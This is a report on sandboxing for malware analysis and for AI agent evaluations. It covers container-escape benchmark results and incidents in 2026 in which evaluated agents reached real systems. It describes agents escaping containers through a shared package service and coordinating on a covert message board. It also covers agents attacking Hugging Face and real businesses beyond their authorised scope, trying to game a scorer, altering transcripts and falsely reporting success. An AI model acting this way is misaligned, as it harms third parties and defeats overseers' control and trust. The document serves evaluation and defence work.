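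Malware often failed to run properly even in the prepared sandbox. About 70% of samples from Formbook, a newer family, failed because of their defences against analysis. Samples from another family, Blacknet, crashed in 72% of cases because software was missing or the malware did not work on Windows 10. A blank report can therefore mean that a program evaded analysis, was incompatible with the sandbox or was harmless, and an automated system may treat all three cases the same way.

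It is also unclear what an ideal sandbox should imitate, because real computers differ. *When Malware Changed Its Mind*, a 2023 USENIX Enigma talk, used data from 5.6 million real computers to show that malware can behave differently across machines and over time. Even a perfect copy of one person's computer would show only what the malware does on that computer.

### Deciding which connections to allow

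Much malware does little until it contacts its operators' servers for instructions, which may tell it to send spam, overload websites or attack other computers. *GQ* (Kreibich, Weaver and colleagues, 2011) complained that researchers often treated this danger superficially or ignored it. The developers of one sandbox had simply acknowledged that it might harm other machines on the network. At the other extreme, researchers at Botlab, a spam-monitoring project, stopped analysing new malware. They had used fixed limits on connections, but decided that even a harmless-looking message might set off attacks by other infected computers.

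GQ was a farm of machines for running malware, which Kreibich and colleagues had developed and operated for six years. All traffic went through a gateway, and a containment server determined how to handle each connection based on its source, destination and contents. The system could allow the connection, block it, slow it down, change its contents or redirect it to a machine inside the farm that stood in for the real destination. A separate filter limited how many connections the malware could make.

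To work out these rules for each new sample, the researchers first redirected all its outgoing traffic to a server that accepted any connection but gave no meaningful reply. By looking at what the malware tried to send, they could often distinguish requests for instructions from attacks. They then allowed only the requests they believed were safe, and defined them as narrowly as possible. Allowing all web traffic, for example, would have been too broad, because the same malware might use the web both to fetch instructions and to attack websites. They kept rerunning the sample and adjusting the rules until it could receive instructions but could not attack anyone outside.

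This took a lot of manual work, but Kreibich and colleagues didn't regard it as wasted, because working out what to allow taught them a good deal about the malware. GQ had no way to verify that a finished set of rules worked as intended, which they called a deficiency. The permitted connections still gave the malware outbound access, and their safety depended on how well the researchers had understood the traffic.

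Malware could sometimes detect the redirection. Sandbox operators commonly sent outgoing email to their own mail server, and Lindorfer and colleagues found that some spam programs checked whether they had reached the genuine one. To pass as genuine, the sandbox's server has to give the answers the malware checks for, which is hard when those answers can change at any time.

Live connections can also prevent an analyst from repeating a result. Graziano, Leita and Balzarotti pointed out in *Towards Network Containment in Malware Analysis Systems* (2012) that the outside servers affect what malware does but are beyond the analyst's control. Kirat and colleagues reduced this problem by running each sample in all four systems at the same time and giving identical replies to its address lookups and email traffic in each system. Evaluators who give AI agents cached or simulated web pages gain the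 same kind of control, at a similar risk to realism.

GQ's network rules also relied on the assumption, shared by other researchers who ran malware in virtual machines, that the malware could not break out of them. Kreibich and colleagues allowed for malware that took over the entire guest, but not for an attack on the hypervisor. An evaluator who asks an AI agent to look for a way out of its sandbox cannot assume that escape is impossible.

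### Rules for experiments, and what analysts still get wrong

*Prudent Practices for Designing Malware Experiments* (Rossow, Dietrich and colleagues, 2012) proposed rules for research that involves running malware. Co-authors Christian Kreibich and Vern Paxson had also worked on GQ. Rossow wrote that the project began when the team noticed that methods that worked well in the laboratory could do much worse in the real world.

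A summary by Fraunhofer FKIE, a German research institute, lists 18 points in four groups: correct data, transparency about the experiment, realism and safety. Realism covers whether the experiment is relevant to the real world, what stimuli the malware receives and what access it has. Safety covers how researchers deploy and contain the malware. Realism and safety overlap because containment affects the results. A reader who doesn't know which connections a sandbox allowed cannot tell whether a program was inactive by nature or because it could not reach its server.

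The review by Alrawi and colleagues found that fewer than 40% of the papers it reviewed documented the settings of the analysis, such as the software installed, the simulated user activity and the length of each run. Safety or ethics was discussed in 46% of the papers on detecting malware and 35% of those observing known malware. None of the papers on overcoming evasion discussed either, although they aimed to make malware do more.

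Researchers ran a sample more than once in fewer than 20% of the observational studies, so most could not tell how much a sample's behaviour varied by chance. In many papers on detection, they ran malware for two to six minutes and gave no direct reason for the choice. Operators also improved their sandboxes during long-running studies, and the Anubis sandbox changed so much during one five-year study that its earlier and later reports were not consistent.

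A high score can hide these faults. Alrawi and colleagues trained programs to assign malware to the right family from sandbox reports. The best one was right 96.5% of the time with reports from the prepared sandbox and 70.3% with reports from the default one. The default sandbox had recorded little or no activity for several families, and the researchers suspected that the program had partly learned to recognise families by what was missing from their reports. So although 70.3% may look respectable with eight families to choose from, the program might fail once someone fixed the sandbox.

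They recommend testing a sandbox on malware whose behaviour is known and comparing the sandbox's records with that behaviour. They also advise running some samples in both a carefully prepared environment and a plain one. Through manual checks of this kind, they found that the Blacknet samples were crashing, whereas from an automated report they might have concluded that the samples did nothing.

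## Measuring whether agents can break out of containers

Malware analysts mostly assumed that their samples would not break out of a virtual machine. People who test AI agents have started to measure whether such assumptions hold, beginning with containers, which many agents run in and which are easier to escape than virtual machines.

### Where the agent's commands run

AISI released the Inspect Sandboxing Toolkit in August 2025 because the sandboxes then available were too limited for testing agents. Some, for example, ran Python code safely but gave the agent no files or internet access. AISI also helped its American counterpart, the Centre for AI Standards and Innovation, and the independent testing organisations METR and Apollo Research to adopt the toolkit.

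The toolkit gives Inspect three plugins for building sandboxes. The first uses Docker Compose to set up one or more containers, and is the easiest to start with. The second uses Kubernetes, which manages containers across a group of machines and starts or stops them as needed. The third uses Proxmox to create virtual machines for high-risk evaluations. Tests send commands to all three through the same interface, so an evaluator can strengthen the sandbox without rewriting the whole test.

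Inspect runs and scores the test from outside the sandbox and sends in only commands, so the agent has no direct access to it. METR keeps the same separation in Hawk, its platform for running Inspect evaluations. A trusted program outside the sandbox makes every call to the model, and the credentials for those calls never enter the agent's environment.

This separation can fail in two ways. AISI warns that setting up a sandbox does not automatically move a tool's code into it, so a badly written tool could run the agent's code on the evaluator's machine. A hostile agent might try to attack Inspect from inside the sandbox. When AISI released the toolkit, it treated such attacks as a future risk and was more worried about agents damaging infrastructure by accident.

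### Choosing a level of isolation

AISI's guidance divides isolation into tooling, host and network. Tooling covers which tools the model has and whether it can run code. Host isolation stops the model from damaging or taking over the machine running the sandbox, and network isolation limits which other systems it can contact. An evaluator can set each of these separately. A question-and-answer test may need no sandbox, while a hacking test may need a virtual machine and a small closed network. AISI leaves the choice for each evaluation to the senior person responsible and the technical lead.

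METR's *Isolation Levels* describes two levels for evaluators to choose between. The "standard" level is usually an ordinary container whose network access depends on the task, and the "strict" level is for any evaluation that can run under it. At the strict level, containers have no special privileges, a protective layer separates them from the host's kernel, and a task cannot enable its own network access. If one of these controls is unavailable, the evaluation does not start. This prevents the kind of mistake that is easy to make with Inspect's Docker sandboxes, where a custom configuration can silently restore internet access.

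None of METR's protective layers supports graphics processors, so any part of a task that needs one has to run in an ordinary container. Monitoring can also slow programs down. In one of METR's virtual-machine setups, each program has to wait until the system has recorded its start. A script that launched programs one after another started about 35 a second in that setup, compared with about 410 in a setup without the wait.

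### Why containers are weaker than virtual machines

Programs send requests to the kernel for tasks such as opening a file or starting another program. In an ordinary container, these requests go to the host's kernel, which also keeps the containers apart. An agent that takes over that kernel controls everything running on the machine, so a single kernel flaw can be enough to escape. In a virtual machine, the same flaw gives the agent control only of the virtual machine's own kernel. It would also have to get past the hypervisor to reach the host.

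gVisor and microVMs are options in between. gVisor imitates a kernel, so an agent's requests go to the imitation and an attack written for the host's kernel does not reach its target. However, the imitation differs visibly from an ordinary kernel, which gives an agent another way to recognise a sandbox. A microVM is a lightweight virtual machine with its own kernel. Docker is best known for containers, but its product for running AI coding agents puts each agent in its own microVM.

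An agent can also escape a container that has no software flaws if an administrator has given the container powers over the host. AISI has made Inspect reject Docker containers with write access to the host's files unless the evaluator explicitly allows it. This check does not cover other dangerous settings, and Inspect does not check whether the host has the latest security updates. AISI also advises against relying on an agent's lack of administrator rights inside its container, since a capable model may obtain them.

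*Quantifying Frontier LLM Capabilities for Container Sandbox Escape* (Marchand, O Cathain et al., 2026) measures how often agents escape when a container is the only barrier. It cites advice from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, which recommends a hypervisor as the minimum, with a container inside it to remove unnecessary privileges.

### A sandbox inside a sandbox

The benchmark SandboxEscapeBench came out in March 2026. For each run, Inspect creates a virtual machine, puts a flag in its files, and starts a container with a deliberate weakness. The agent can run commands only inside the container and succeeds if it submits the flag. The virtual machine is the host from the agent's point of view, but it is itself a sandbox on the evaluators' real computer.

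This nested design lets the evaluators plant serious weaknesses safely. Some scenarios even use a flawed kernel in the virtual machine, which the agent can attack from inside the container because the container shares that kernel. An agent that escapes the container gains control of a disposable virtual machine. The hypervisor has to keep the agent inside that machine, and the evaluators plant no weakness in it.

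The protection doesn't extend to the network. The agents had no search tool, but they could connect to the internet from the container, and an agent with that access could harm outsiders without escaping. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents reached a real company, Hugging Face, from an evaluation.

The instructions present the agent as an authorised security tester. They tell it that it is in a container, that it should escape, and where the flag is, but it has to find the weakness itself. The agent usually has administrator rights inside the container. Nobody watches for an attack, so it does not need to be stealthy.

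Requiring the flag gives a clear measure of success. METR advises evaluators to judge an escape by whether the agent reached the host, because gVisor imitates some features that look dangerous but don't provide access to it. The flag also guards against false reports of success. Marchand and colleagues found that DeepSeek-R1 reported success in 87% of its sampled failed runs.

An agent can get the correct flag without using the planted weakness. While building the benchmark, the researchers found four unintended routes. Two relied on default login details left by the virtual machine's setup, and two on kernel flaws other than the intended one. The researchers closed these routes and read transcripts of successful runs to look for more. Such oversights are probably common elsewhere, since even security specialists left default logins in a test about escaping.

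### The eighteen scenarios

Four of the 18 scenarios involve orchestration software, which manages groups of containers. Eight involve the software that runs a container, including unsafe settings and excessive privileges. The other six involve the kernel or how the container shares it.

A security expert rated each scenario from 1 to 5 by how long a professional familiar with container escapes would need to complete it. Level 1 covers obvious configuration mistakes that take less than ten minutes to exploit, and level 2 covers well-known techniques that take up to half an hour. Level 3 requires knowledge of a specific weakness or several steps. Level 4 involves complex flaws that need research, and level 5 involves kernel flaws or sophisticated attacks on container software, which take one to two hours.

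Two more experts rated the scenarios independently. No two experts ever differed by more than two levels, but each pair agreed exactly on only 9 to 11 of the 18 scenarios. The levels are therefore a rough guide, especially the upper ones.

### How often the agents escaped

Each model made five attempts at each scenario. The first group of models could use up to 2.5 million tokens (the small pieces of text a model reads and writes) per attempt. Marchand and colleagues later added newer models with a limit of 100 million. The table shows the percentage of successful attempts, with the number of scenarios at each level in brackets.

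| Model | Level 1 (3) | Level 2 (3) | Level 3 (7) | Level 4 (2) | Level 5 (3) | All (18) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Up to 2.5 million tokens** | | | | | | |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 47 | 47 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 16 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 67 | 40 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 18 |
| GPT-5.2 | 87 | 73 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 27 |
| GPT-5 | 100 | 100 | 41 | 0 | 0 | 49 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 100 | 100 | 41 | 0 | 14 | 52 |
| **Up to 100 million tokens** | | | | | | |
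| GPT-5.5 | 100 | 87 | 66 | 0 | 47 | 64 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100 | 100 | 69 | 0 | 33 | 66 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 100 | 100 | 71 | 0 | 47 | 68 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 100 | 100 | 86 | 30 | 87 | 84 |

GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 escaped every time in the six scenarios at levels 1 and 2, all of which involve unsafe settings or excessive privileges. Smaller models could exploit the simplest configuration mistakes but failed when an attack needed several steps.

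Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, solved every scenario at least once. Claude Opus 4.5, released less than five months earlier, had solved about half. The public benchmark is now saturated, so it can do little to distinguish the strongest models, though it can still show whether a weaker model is dangerous. AISI has kept a private set of scenarios for its own tests.

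The later models also had 40 times as many tokens, so the table alone doesn't show how much of the gain came from better models and how much from longer attempts.

The experts' difficulty ratings did not match the models' success rates. Mythos Preview succeeded in 87% of attempts at level 5 but 30% at level 4, and four other models solved some level 5 scenarios but none at level 4. The models may be worse at orchestration, which both level 4 scenarios involve, but two scenarios are too few to tell.

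GPT-5.2 did much worse than the older GPT-5. Marchand and colleagues suggest that changes in training may have weakened its skills as an agent. Unwillingness could also explain part of the drop. GPT-5.2 used language that sounded like a refusal in about 46% of its runs, often asking for proof of authorisation. It stopped using its tools early in 92% of its failures, while Claude Opus 4.5 never did.

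### Crashes

In the longer attempts, models sometimes crashed the container or the whole virtual machine with their own attacks and could not continue, a problem the first round had not revealed. This happened in all 14 of Mythos Preview's failed attempts and in 47% to 65% of the failures of the other three newer models. After a crash, the models often tried to tell the evaluators what had happened.

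Marchand and colleagues count these runs as failures because a crash in real use would attract attention and stop the agent. That makes sense for a test of successful escapes, but the score is then a poor guide to how much damage an agent could do. If a container runs directly on a shared machine, an attack that crashes the kernel stops everyone else's work on that machine, even though the agent never gets out.

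### More tokens and more attempts

Each tenfold increase in tokens raised the success rate by about the same number of percentage points. Many runs in the first round cost only about a dollar, so an attacker could afford to let a model work for longer or try again.

Retrying can help a great deal. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is

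1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

A model that escapes in 20% of attempts has about a 67% chance of escaping at least once in five attempts. The average success rate therefore understates the risk when an agent can retry after failing. The 67% figure doesn't apply if the first failure alerts someone who then shuts the agent down, which is one reason to monitor a sandbox even when its isolation seems strong.

Whether it is better to use tokens on one long attempt or several short ones depends on the weakness. In some scenarios, nearly all successful attempts needed a similar number of tokens, so shorter ones had little chance. In others, the number varied widely, and several short attempts could work well. The smooth trend holds only across the whole set of scenarios. A model that fails to exploit one weakness with 100,000 tokens might still succeed with more.

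In the 100-million-token runs, success on the harder scenarios stopped rising as the models used more tokens. Marchand and colleagues attribute this largely to the crashes, so the plateau may not reflect a limit on the models' ability.

They also tested the effect of telling the agent which weakness to look for. With fewer than 100,000 tokens, this hint helped both GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 considerably, which suggests that agents spend much of their early effort finding the weakness. With more tokens, the hint roughly doubled Opus 4.5's success on hard scenarios but made little difference to GPT-5. The researchers suspect that a hint can make GPT-5 narrow its search too soon and miss details it would need later.

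### Known weaknesses and maintained sandboxes

AISI reported in March that every successful escape had exploited a weakness that was already public. This is partly because the researchers planted only documented weaknesses with known methods of attack. Eight of the scenarios depend on unsafe settings or privileges, and the other ten on specific software flaws that became public between 2016 and 2024. The models' training data may have included descriptions of many of these.

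An administrator can remove the weaknesses in the first group by configuring containers correctly, and those in the second by installing updates. How often an agent escapes in practice therefore depends on how many containers have such weaknesses. The benchmark doesn't measure this, so an 84% success rate doesn't mean Mythos Preview would escape from 84% of real containers. AISI says the simpler mistakes are common in developers' tools and hastily built tests.

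The benchmark does not show that a fully updated container is safe. It needs a fixed set of problems, so it leaves out undiscovered flaws and provides no evidence about whether agents can find them. Its agents were also fairly simple, without web search or long-term memory, and Marchand and colleagues expect that better-equipped ones might do better. They recommend treating an ordinary Docker container as insufficient by default.

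The scores don't apply to virtual machines either, since the benchmark excludes attacks on the hypervisor. Red-teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses, has shown that virtual machines are not escape-proof.

The benchmark also does not score agents for sending data out through a network filter. Inspect Evals' *SandboxBench* does so in three of its 15 challenges. Another eight involve escaping from Docker containers, and four involve finding passwords or other credentials that the evaluators planted.

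SandboxEscapeBench evaluates capability by instructing agents to escape. *Measuring and mitigating agent sandbox escape with Siren* (O'Rahilly and Kaviani, 2026) tested willingness instead, by giving models routine tasks in weakened sandboxes without asking them to escape.

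## The OpenAI agents that reached Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents escaped a sandbox at OpenAI without anyone asking them to and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI was measuring its models' hacking ability with ExploitGym, the benchmark by Wang and colleagues, and the agents broke in to try to cheat on it.

Two detailed accounts appeared on August 26: a technical report by OpenAI and *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, by Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026). Wijk and Cotra work at METR, and Greenblatt at Redwood Research, an AI safety research group. OpenAI let them study the agents' transcripts and messages at its offices for six days.

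### The environment as designed

OpenAI ran each agent in its own container and controlled network access separately. In the ExploitGym runs, the agents had no direct internet connection. They could still install software, which hacking often requires, from an internal service running JFrog's Artifactory. Artifactory kept copies of public software packages and downloaded new ones when needed. OpenAI used this service because it wanted to limit the containers' contact with outside servers and make installation more reliable.

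In its first public statement, OpenAI (2026) called this "a highly isolated environment". The design was not unusual. In *OpenAI's accidental cyberattack against Hugging Face is science fiction that happened*, the software developer Willison (2026) describes package access through a controlled proxy as a common pattern. Wang and colleagues had used a similar design, partly to stop agents from looking up answers.

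However, the containers all relied on the same package service, Artifactory, and OpenAI had given many of them the same login for it. Artifactory also needed an outside connection to fetch new packages.

ExploitGym has 898 tasks, all based on real flaws: 520 in ordinary programs, 185 in the JavaScript engine used by Chrome and related browsers, and 193 in the Linux kernel. The agent receives a flawed program, a description of the flaw and an input that triggers it, and must use these to build an attack that runs its own commands on the target and captures a flag. Wang and colleagues allowed two hours per task, but the strongest model was still solving new tasks when they extended the limit to six. OpenAI gave some agents enough budget to run for days.

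OpenAI switched off its hacking filters, as is common in tests of hacking ability. The agents also ran without two other product safeguards: the standard instructions about staying within bounds and a second model that reviews risky actions. In preliminary experiments after the incident, OpenAI found that its product software and instructions could make agents more than 100 times less likely to compromise systems outside the task. A test of hacking ability may not need to omit instructions to leave other systems alone.

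The agents' one relevant instruction was to use the flaw named in the task, and the prompt stated that any other approach would fail.

About 95% of the agents in the attack ran on a research model that OpenAI never intended to release. OpenAI had trained it to be persistent and to work well with other agents. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which is publicly available.

### Warnings from May to early July

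The first signs came during training. On May 8, an agent had to complete a spreadsheet using files on Google Drive, which it could not reach. OpenAI had not meant to set an impossible task. The agent kept trying for a long time. It failed to reach the internet through Artifactory but left a file there. On May 12, another agent that lacked a file it needed left a note on Artifactory: "Agent seeks [filename]; upload if found!" Other agents found such notes the next day and began adding their own.

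This required no hacking, because the shared login let agents write to the service as well as read from it. By May 26, agents had also exploited a flaw in Artifactory to reach the internet. Around then, a team at OpenAI saw an agent using the message board and also saw cases of forbidden internet access. Agents were still using the service to communicate a month later.

On June 26, agents in an ExploitGym run exploited a flaw in how Artifactory issued credentials and gained administrator control of it. The next day, a security tool flagged something in the research network that was checking which services other machines offered. Staff traced this to the ExploitGym run and found that the agents were also using Artifactory as a message board and as a way into the rest of the network. The staff on call advised that there was no need to stop the run.

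OpenAI thus had much of the important information two weeks before the attack on Hugging Face. The monitoring had worked, and the investigators had understood what the agents were doing, but they did not treat it as an escape. The alert may have seemed less serious because probing a network is normal in a hacking test, though OpenAI does not give that reason. It concedes that some early signals could have triggered an earlier response, and that such behaviour does not always fit its usual categories of safety or security incident.

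The agents used Artifactory so heavily that it stopped working late on July 4. Staff investigated on July 5 and found an administrator account and new code that nobody at OpenAI had authorised. They took the service offline. Over two days, they rebuilt it, removed the shared login from new runs and blocked the functions that the agents had exploited. OpenAI reported the flaw to JFrog on July 6 and resumed its hacking evaluations on July 7.

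According to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for incident response did not yet know about the message board or understand why the communication mattered. They had treated the episode as a break-in through a software flaw and fixed the flaw. The agents still shared a package service, and many of their tasks were still impossible. The rebuild erased the old messages, but the research model had trained during the weeks when the board and the route to the internet were open. OpenAI found that this training had reinforced the model's habit of using improvised channels.

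### From the package service to Hugging Face

Just after midnight on July 8 (all times are UTC), agents reached an outside website, the public bug tracker from which Wang and colleagues had taken their browser tasks. Later that day agents found a new way to leave messages on Artifactory, using only the permissions they needed to install packages. Within three hours of the first message on what became the main board, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages.

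Wijk and colleagues estimate that about 1,200 agents used this board by July 13 and sent more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them took part in the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, so most never used the board.

On July 9, two agents separately broke out of their containers into the virtual machine around them. One then tried to connect to the internet. OpenAI's outer network controls blocked it as designed, but it got around them through Artifactory, the package service. Escaping the container was not necessary, since other agents had reached the internet the day before.

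Once online, agents took over a customer's application at Modal, a cloud computing company, which gave them a more convenient connection. They also stored files in an account at another company, using leaked login details. On July 10, one agent found 14 working Hugging Face logins in a public dataset and posted them on the board.

The serious break-in began early on July 11, when an agent uploaded a malicious dataset that made a Hugging Face server return confidential information. Hundreds of agents dropped other projects to join. That afternoon, one of them ran its own commands on a Hugging Face server. OpenAI later reported that agents had run code on 41 of Hugging Face's data-processing workers, taken full control of at least one machine and downloaded four private code repositories. Less than 13 hours after first running code on a worker, they had administrator access to several groups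 of machines. According to the security company Elastic, Hugging Face later reconstructed more than 17,000 events from the attack.

Around 01:30 on July 12, many of the agents, including the main coordinators of the attack, stopped at the same moment. Wijk and colleagues suspect that an outside process ended the agents' runs, but do not know what it was. Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents on July 13.

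Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on July 16, attributed the intrusion to an autonomous AI agent system, but the company did not know whose it was. The next day OpenAI, as a customer, asked Hugging Face whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data.

OpenAI discovered its role only after agents attacked its own systems. On July 19, agents based on another internal model regained administrator control of Artifactory with the help of material that earlier agents had left behind. Agents also exploited a publicly known kernel flaw to escape from a container belonging to the package service, and then got into OpenAI's cloud systems. SandboxEscapeBench measures this kind of escape, but from the agent's own container instead of a supporting service's.

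A security alert that day led staff to begin stopping the ExploitGym runs about five and a half hours later. On July 20 they found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' stored files. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials after the attack, and its investigators had seen the name of OpenAI's Artifactory server in their evidence. OpenAI announced the connection on July 21.

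### Why the package service was part of the boundary

The phrase "no direct internet access" accurately described the agents' containers but was misleading about the sandbox as a whole, because Artifactory could send requests to outside servers. Anything that controlled Artifactory could do the same. Under Lampson's rule, OpenAI had to either trust Artifactory or confine it as well. OpenAI trusted Artifactory, a complex commercial product that agents could study and attack for days.

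Keeping Artifactory up to date would not have been enough, because several of the flaws were unknown until the agents found them. In a July 28 blog post, Willison (2026) reported that the release notes for a new version credited OpenAI with finding eight flaws. OpenAI had repaired one route in early July, and the agents found another within about a day of the evaluations resuming. Defenders of malware sandboxes have the same problem when they remove traces one at a time. An evaluator has to assume that a supporting service contains undiscovered flaws and ask what an agent could reach after taking it over. OpenAI later removed Artifactory from this environment.

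Artifactory also connected the agents to one another. Each agent had its own container, but Artifactory isn't designed to keep its users' activity separate, and agents could see what others had been downloading. One agent described the board in its reasoning as a "covert mailbox". In 2016, Babcock, Kramár and Yampolskiy listed preventing communication between simultaneous tests among their requirements. A shared service makes this difficult even when every container is secure.

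Communication made the agents more dangerous than the same number working alone. The usual calculation for repeated attempts assumes each one is independent, but the message board soon made one agent's discovery available to hundreds of others. Wijk and colleagues describe one agent that found a way into a Hugging Face server, another that reproduced the method and posted it, and a third that organised the work that followed.

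Some agents risked failing their own tasks to get information for the others. The volunteers usually had little budget left, and other agents sometimes pressured them. An evaluator who judges the danger by what one agent can achieve in one run will miss this kind of cooperation.

### Tasks that nobody had solved

Wang and colleagues did not have a working attack for every ExploitGym task, because such attacks are hard to write, and they warned that some of the flaws might be impossible to exploit. Across all their experiments, models solved at most 239 of the 898 tasks. They also saw a few agents decide that the given flaw was useless and look for a different one in the target program. At OpenAI, agents in the same position also looked for flaws in the sandbox.

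The benchmark included 198 tasks that no model had ever solved in OpenAI's own tests. These made up 22% of the benchmark but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Agents were nearly 50 times as likely to discuss one of these tasks as one that some model had solved.

A task that nobody has solved may still be solvable. But Wijk and colleagues quote an estimate by the benchmark's creators that 30% to 40% of the target programs are impossible to exploit through the intended flaw, well above 22%. The two figures may differ because OpenAI's scorer accepted any correct flag, so a model could have "solved" an impossible task by exploiting another flaw.

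The transcripts also suggest that impossible tasks were one cause of the agents' behavior. The agent that started the main board had concluded that its flaw could not be exploited, and it used its first message to ask for ideas. Another agent justified continuing the attack on Hugging Face by writing "However task impossible, peers doing it."

Impossible tasks cannot be the whole reason agents used the board, though. If OpenAI spread the tasks evenly among its tens of thousands of agents, several thousand would have received one of the 198 unsolved tasks, but only about 1,200 agents in total used the board. OpenAI also found that agents were more likely to join when it let them reason for longer. Agents with impossible tasks tend to keep working for longer too, so the effects of impossible tasks and longer reasoning are hard to separate.

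Training also contributed. OpenAI found that some training tasks had been broken in similar ways, and that agents had earned rewards for getting around the problem. In one task, an agent had to set the time on a social media post, but the interface had no way to do this. The agent gained administrator rights on the machine, used them to change the time, and received the reward. Such probing became more common during one of the research model's training runs.

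OpenAI attributes the incident to a "rare and unexpected confluence of events", including the impossible tasks, the model's persistence and the messages from other agents. But all three had appeared by June, and together they had caused a break-in to Artifactory before the evaluations resumed. Evaluators can't always tell in advance which tasks are impossible, but they can let an agent report a task as broken and give it some credit if the report is correct. An agent with that option would have had less reason to look for another way to pass.

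### What the agents were looking for

In its July statement, OpenAI wrote that the models were "hyperfocused on finding a solution for ExploitGym" and had taken test solutions from Hugging Face's database. Its August report also describes the agents as trying to find solutions online, and treats this as reward hacking, in which a model earns a reward without doing the task as intended.

Wijk and colleagues found a different main motive. Within hours of setting up the board, agents had worked out how to produce the correct flags without attacking their targets, so they no longer needed solutions to get the flags. But they had read the paper by Wang and colleagues, and expected OpenAI to check the transcripts for improperly captured flags in the same way. Many therefore wanted to learn how the scorer worked so they could get it to accept such flags, and hoped that data at Hugging Face would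 contain clues.

The agents attacked Hugging Face to get around that check, but OpenAI had not included it. They could have passed by submitting the flags they already had.

The investigators had an AI model sort the reasons given by 100 agents that joined the attack during the hour with the most new arrivals. An agent could have several reasons.

| Reason in the agent's written reasoning | Agents out of 100 |
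|---|---|
| Learning about the scorer or gaining access to it | 97 |
| Finding solutions or records of other runs | 89 |
| Obtaining shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Exploring whatever turned up | 44 |
| Carrying out another agent's assignment | 25 |
| Resetting the target program | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

When the model had to pick one main reason for each agent, it chose the scorer for about 60% of agents and solutions or records for about 30%. Wijk and colleagues did not have time to check these results carefully. They also note that the two categories overlap, since an agent might look for records of other runs either to copy a solution or to see how the scorer had judged it.

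Both accounts describe agents trying to pass a test dishonestly. The difference between them matters more for prevention, because keeping solutions off the internet would do little to stop an agent that is mainly trying to find out how its work will be scored.

The agents knew that Hugging Face was real and off limits when they attacked it. One wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." The investigators found no case in which an agent concluded that the attack was an intended part of its task. The evidence on this point is clearer than in AISI's incident. Because the agents already knew the target was real, making the test more realistic would probably not have prevented the attack.

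A few agents acted on ethical objections. One recognised the activity as malicious and stayed out. Another vetoed a plan to email a dataset's owner from the hijacked application because it considered this social engineering, and the agent that had proposed the plan dropped it. Such objections rarely had much effect. Of 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack began, over 90% joined in. The investigators found only three to six agents that considered alerting a human, and none that alerted one.

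### How reliable the accounts are

OpenAI limited the investigation to the period from June 26 to July 13, and nearly all the transcripts that Wijk and colleagues read date from July 7 or later. The investigators did not examine the model's training, OpenAI's safeguards or its response to the incident. The account of the warnings in May and June, and of what happened on July 19 and 20, therefore relies largely on OpenAI's own statements. OpenAI's report also drew partly on the investigators' work, so the two sources are not fully independent where they agree.

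OpenAI could remove non-public information from the investigators' report. Wijk and colleagues state that, apart from cuts they mention in the text, OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions. They took no payment but used about $400,000 of free access to OpenAI's models. They acknowledge that concern that companies might stop inviting outside investigators influenced some of their edits, but they stand by their findings.

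The records were nearly complete. In a random sample of 100 messages, the investigators found the exact action that had sent 93 and traced another six to a particular agent. The roughly 1,300 transcripts were harder to interpret. Many were millions of tokens long, so the investigators gave most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. It made mistakes and often adopted the point of view of the agents it was reading about. The investigators saw no sign that it had lied to them, but could not rule this out. The numbers of agents and messages are therefore more reliable than the findings about motives.

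OpenAI reports that no tampering attempt it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors see. Wijk and colleagues, however, found that agents had altered parts of about 7% of the transcripts, apparently only as small tests. The disagreement matters for other evaluations too, because many evaluators read transcripts to decide whether a captured flag should count.

OpenAI has since expanded its automated monitoring of models' written reasoning. It says the expanded system would have caught the early activity and alerted its security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. This is plausible because the agents had been on the internet for about three days by then and wrote openly about cheating and going beyond their task. But OpenAI built the expanded system after it knew what had happened, and the outside investigators did not test the claim.

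An earlier alarm would also have helped only if somebody had acted on it, and nobody did on June 27. Under OpenAI's revised rules, staff who receive a serious alert should pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

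## Evaluations connected to the live internet

OpenAI's agents had to take over a package service to reach the internet. In two other groups of tests that went wrong in 2026, the agents' sandboxes were already connected. Anthropic's models found a connection that nobody knew was open in one group, and AISI had opened the connection on purpose in the other.

### A connection nobody had noticed

Anthropic began reviewing its hacking tests on July 23, two days after OpenAI announced its part in the Hugging Face attack. A week later, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) disclosed that Claude models had broken into the real systems of three organisations. In September, Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) added a fourth case.

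All four incidents happened in capture-the-flag tests built by Irregular, an outside company. The prompts told Claude that it was in a simulation and had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the machines connected, and neither company knew. The prompts set no limits on where Claude could look for the flag, and the hacking filters were off, as is usual in such tests. The incidents spanned seven runs, each with roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work.

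OpenAI had the same problem in the same test environment. OpenAI (2026) disclosed on August 4 that one of its models had attacked a real website whose address happened to match the fictional target's name.

Anthropic acknowledges in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had relied largely on one layer of defence, the environment's configuration. Checking every route to the internet before the tests began might have been enough to prevent the incidents.

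### Two models that misjudged what they could attack

In one test, Claude Opus 4.7 had to break into a fictional company's chat application and find the name of one user. After about 1,800 actions it had not succeeded, so it looked for anything else that belonged to the company and found a real business with almost the same name. The model noted in its reasoning that the website was real and had real users, but it assumed the site was part of the exercise because the name matched and the exercise network could reach it. It downloaded user records, deleted an account and copied chat histories before it lost access. In three other runs of the same test, the model attacked the same business and never stopped on the grounds that the target was real.

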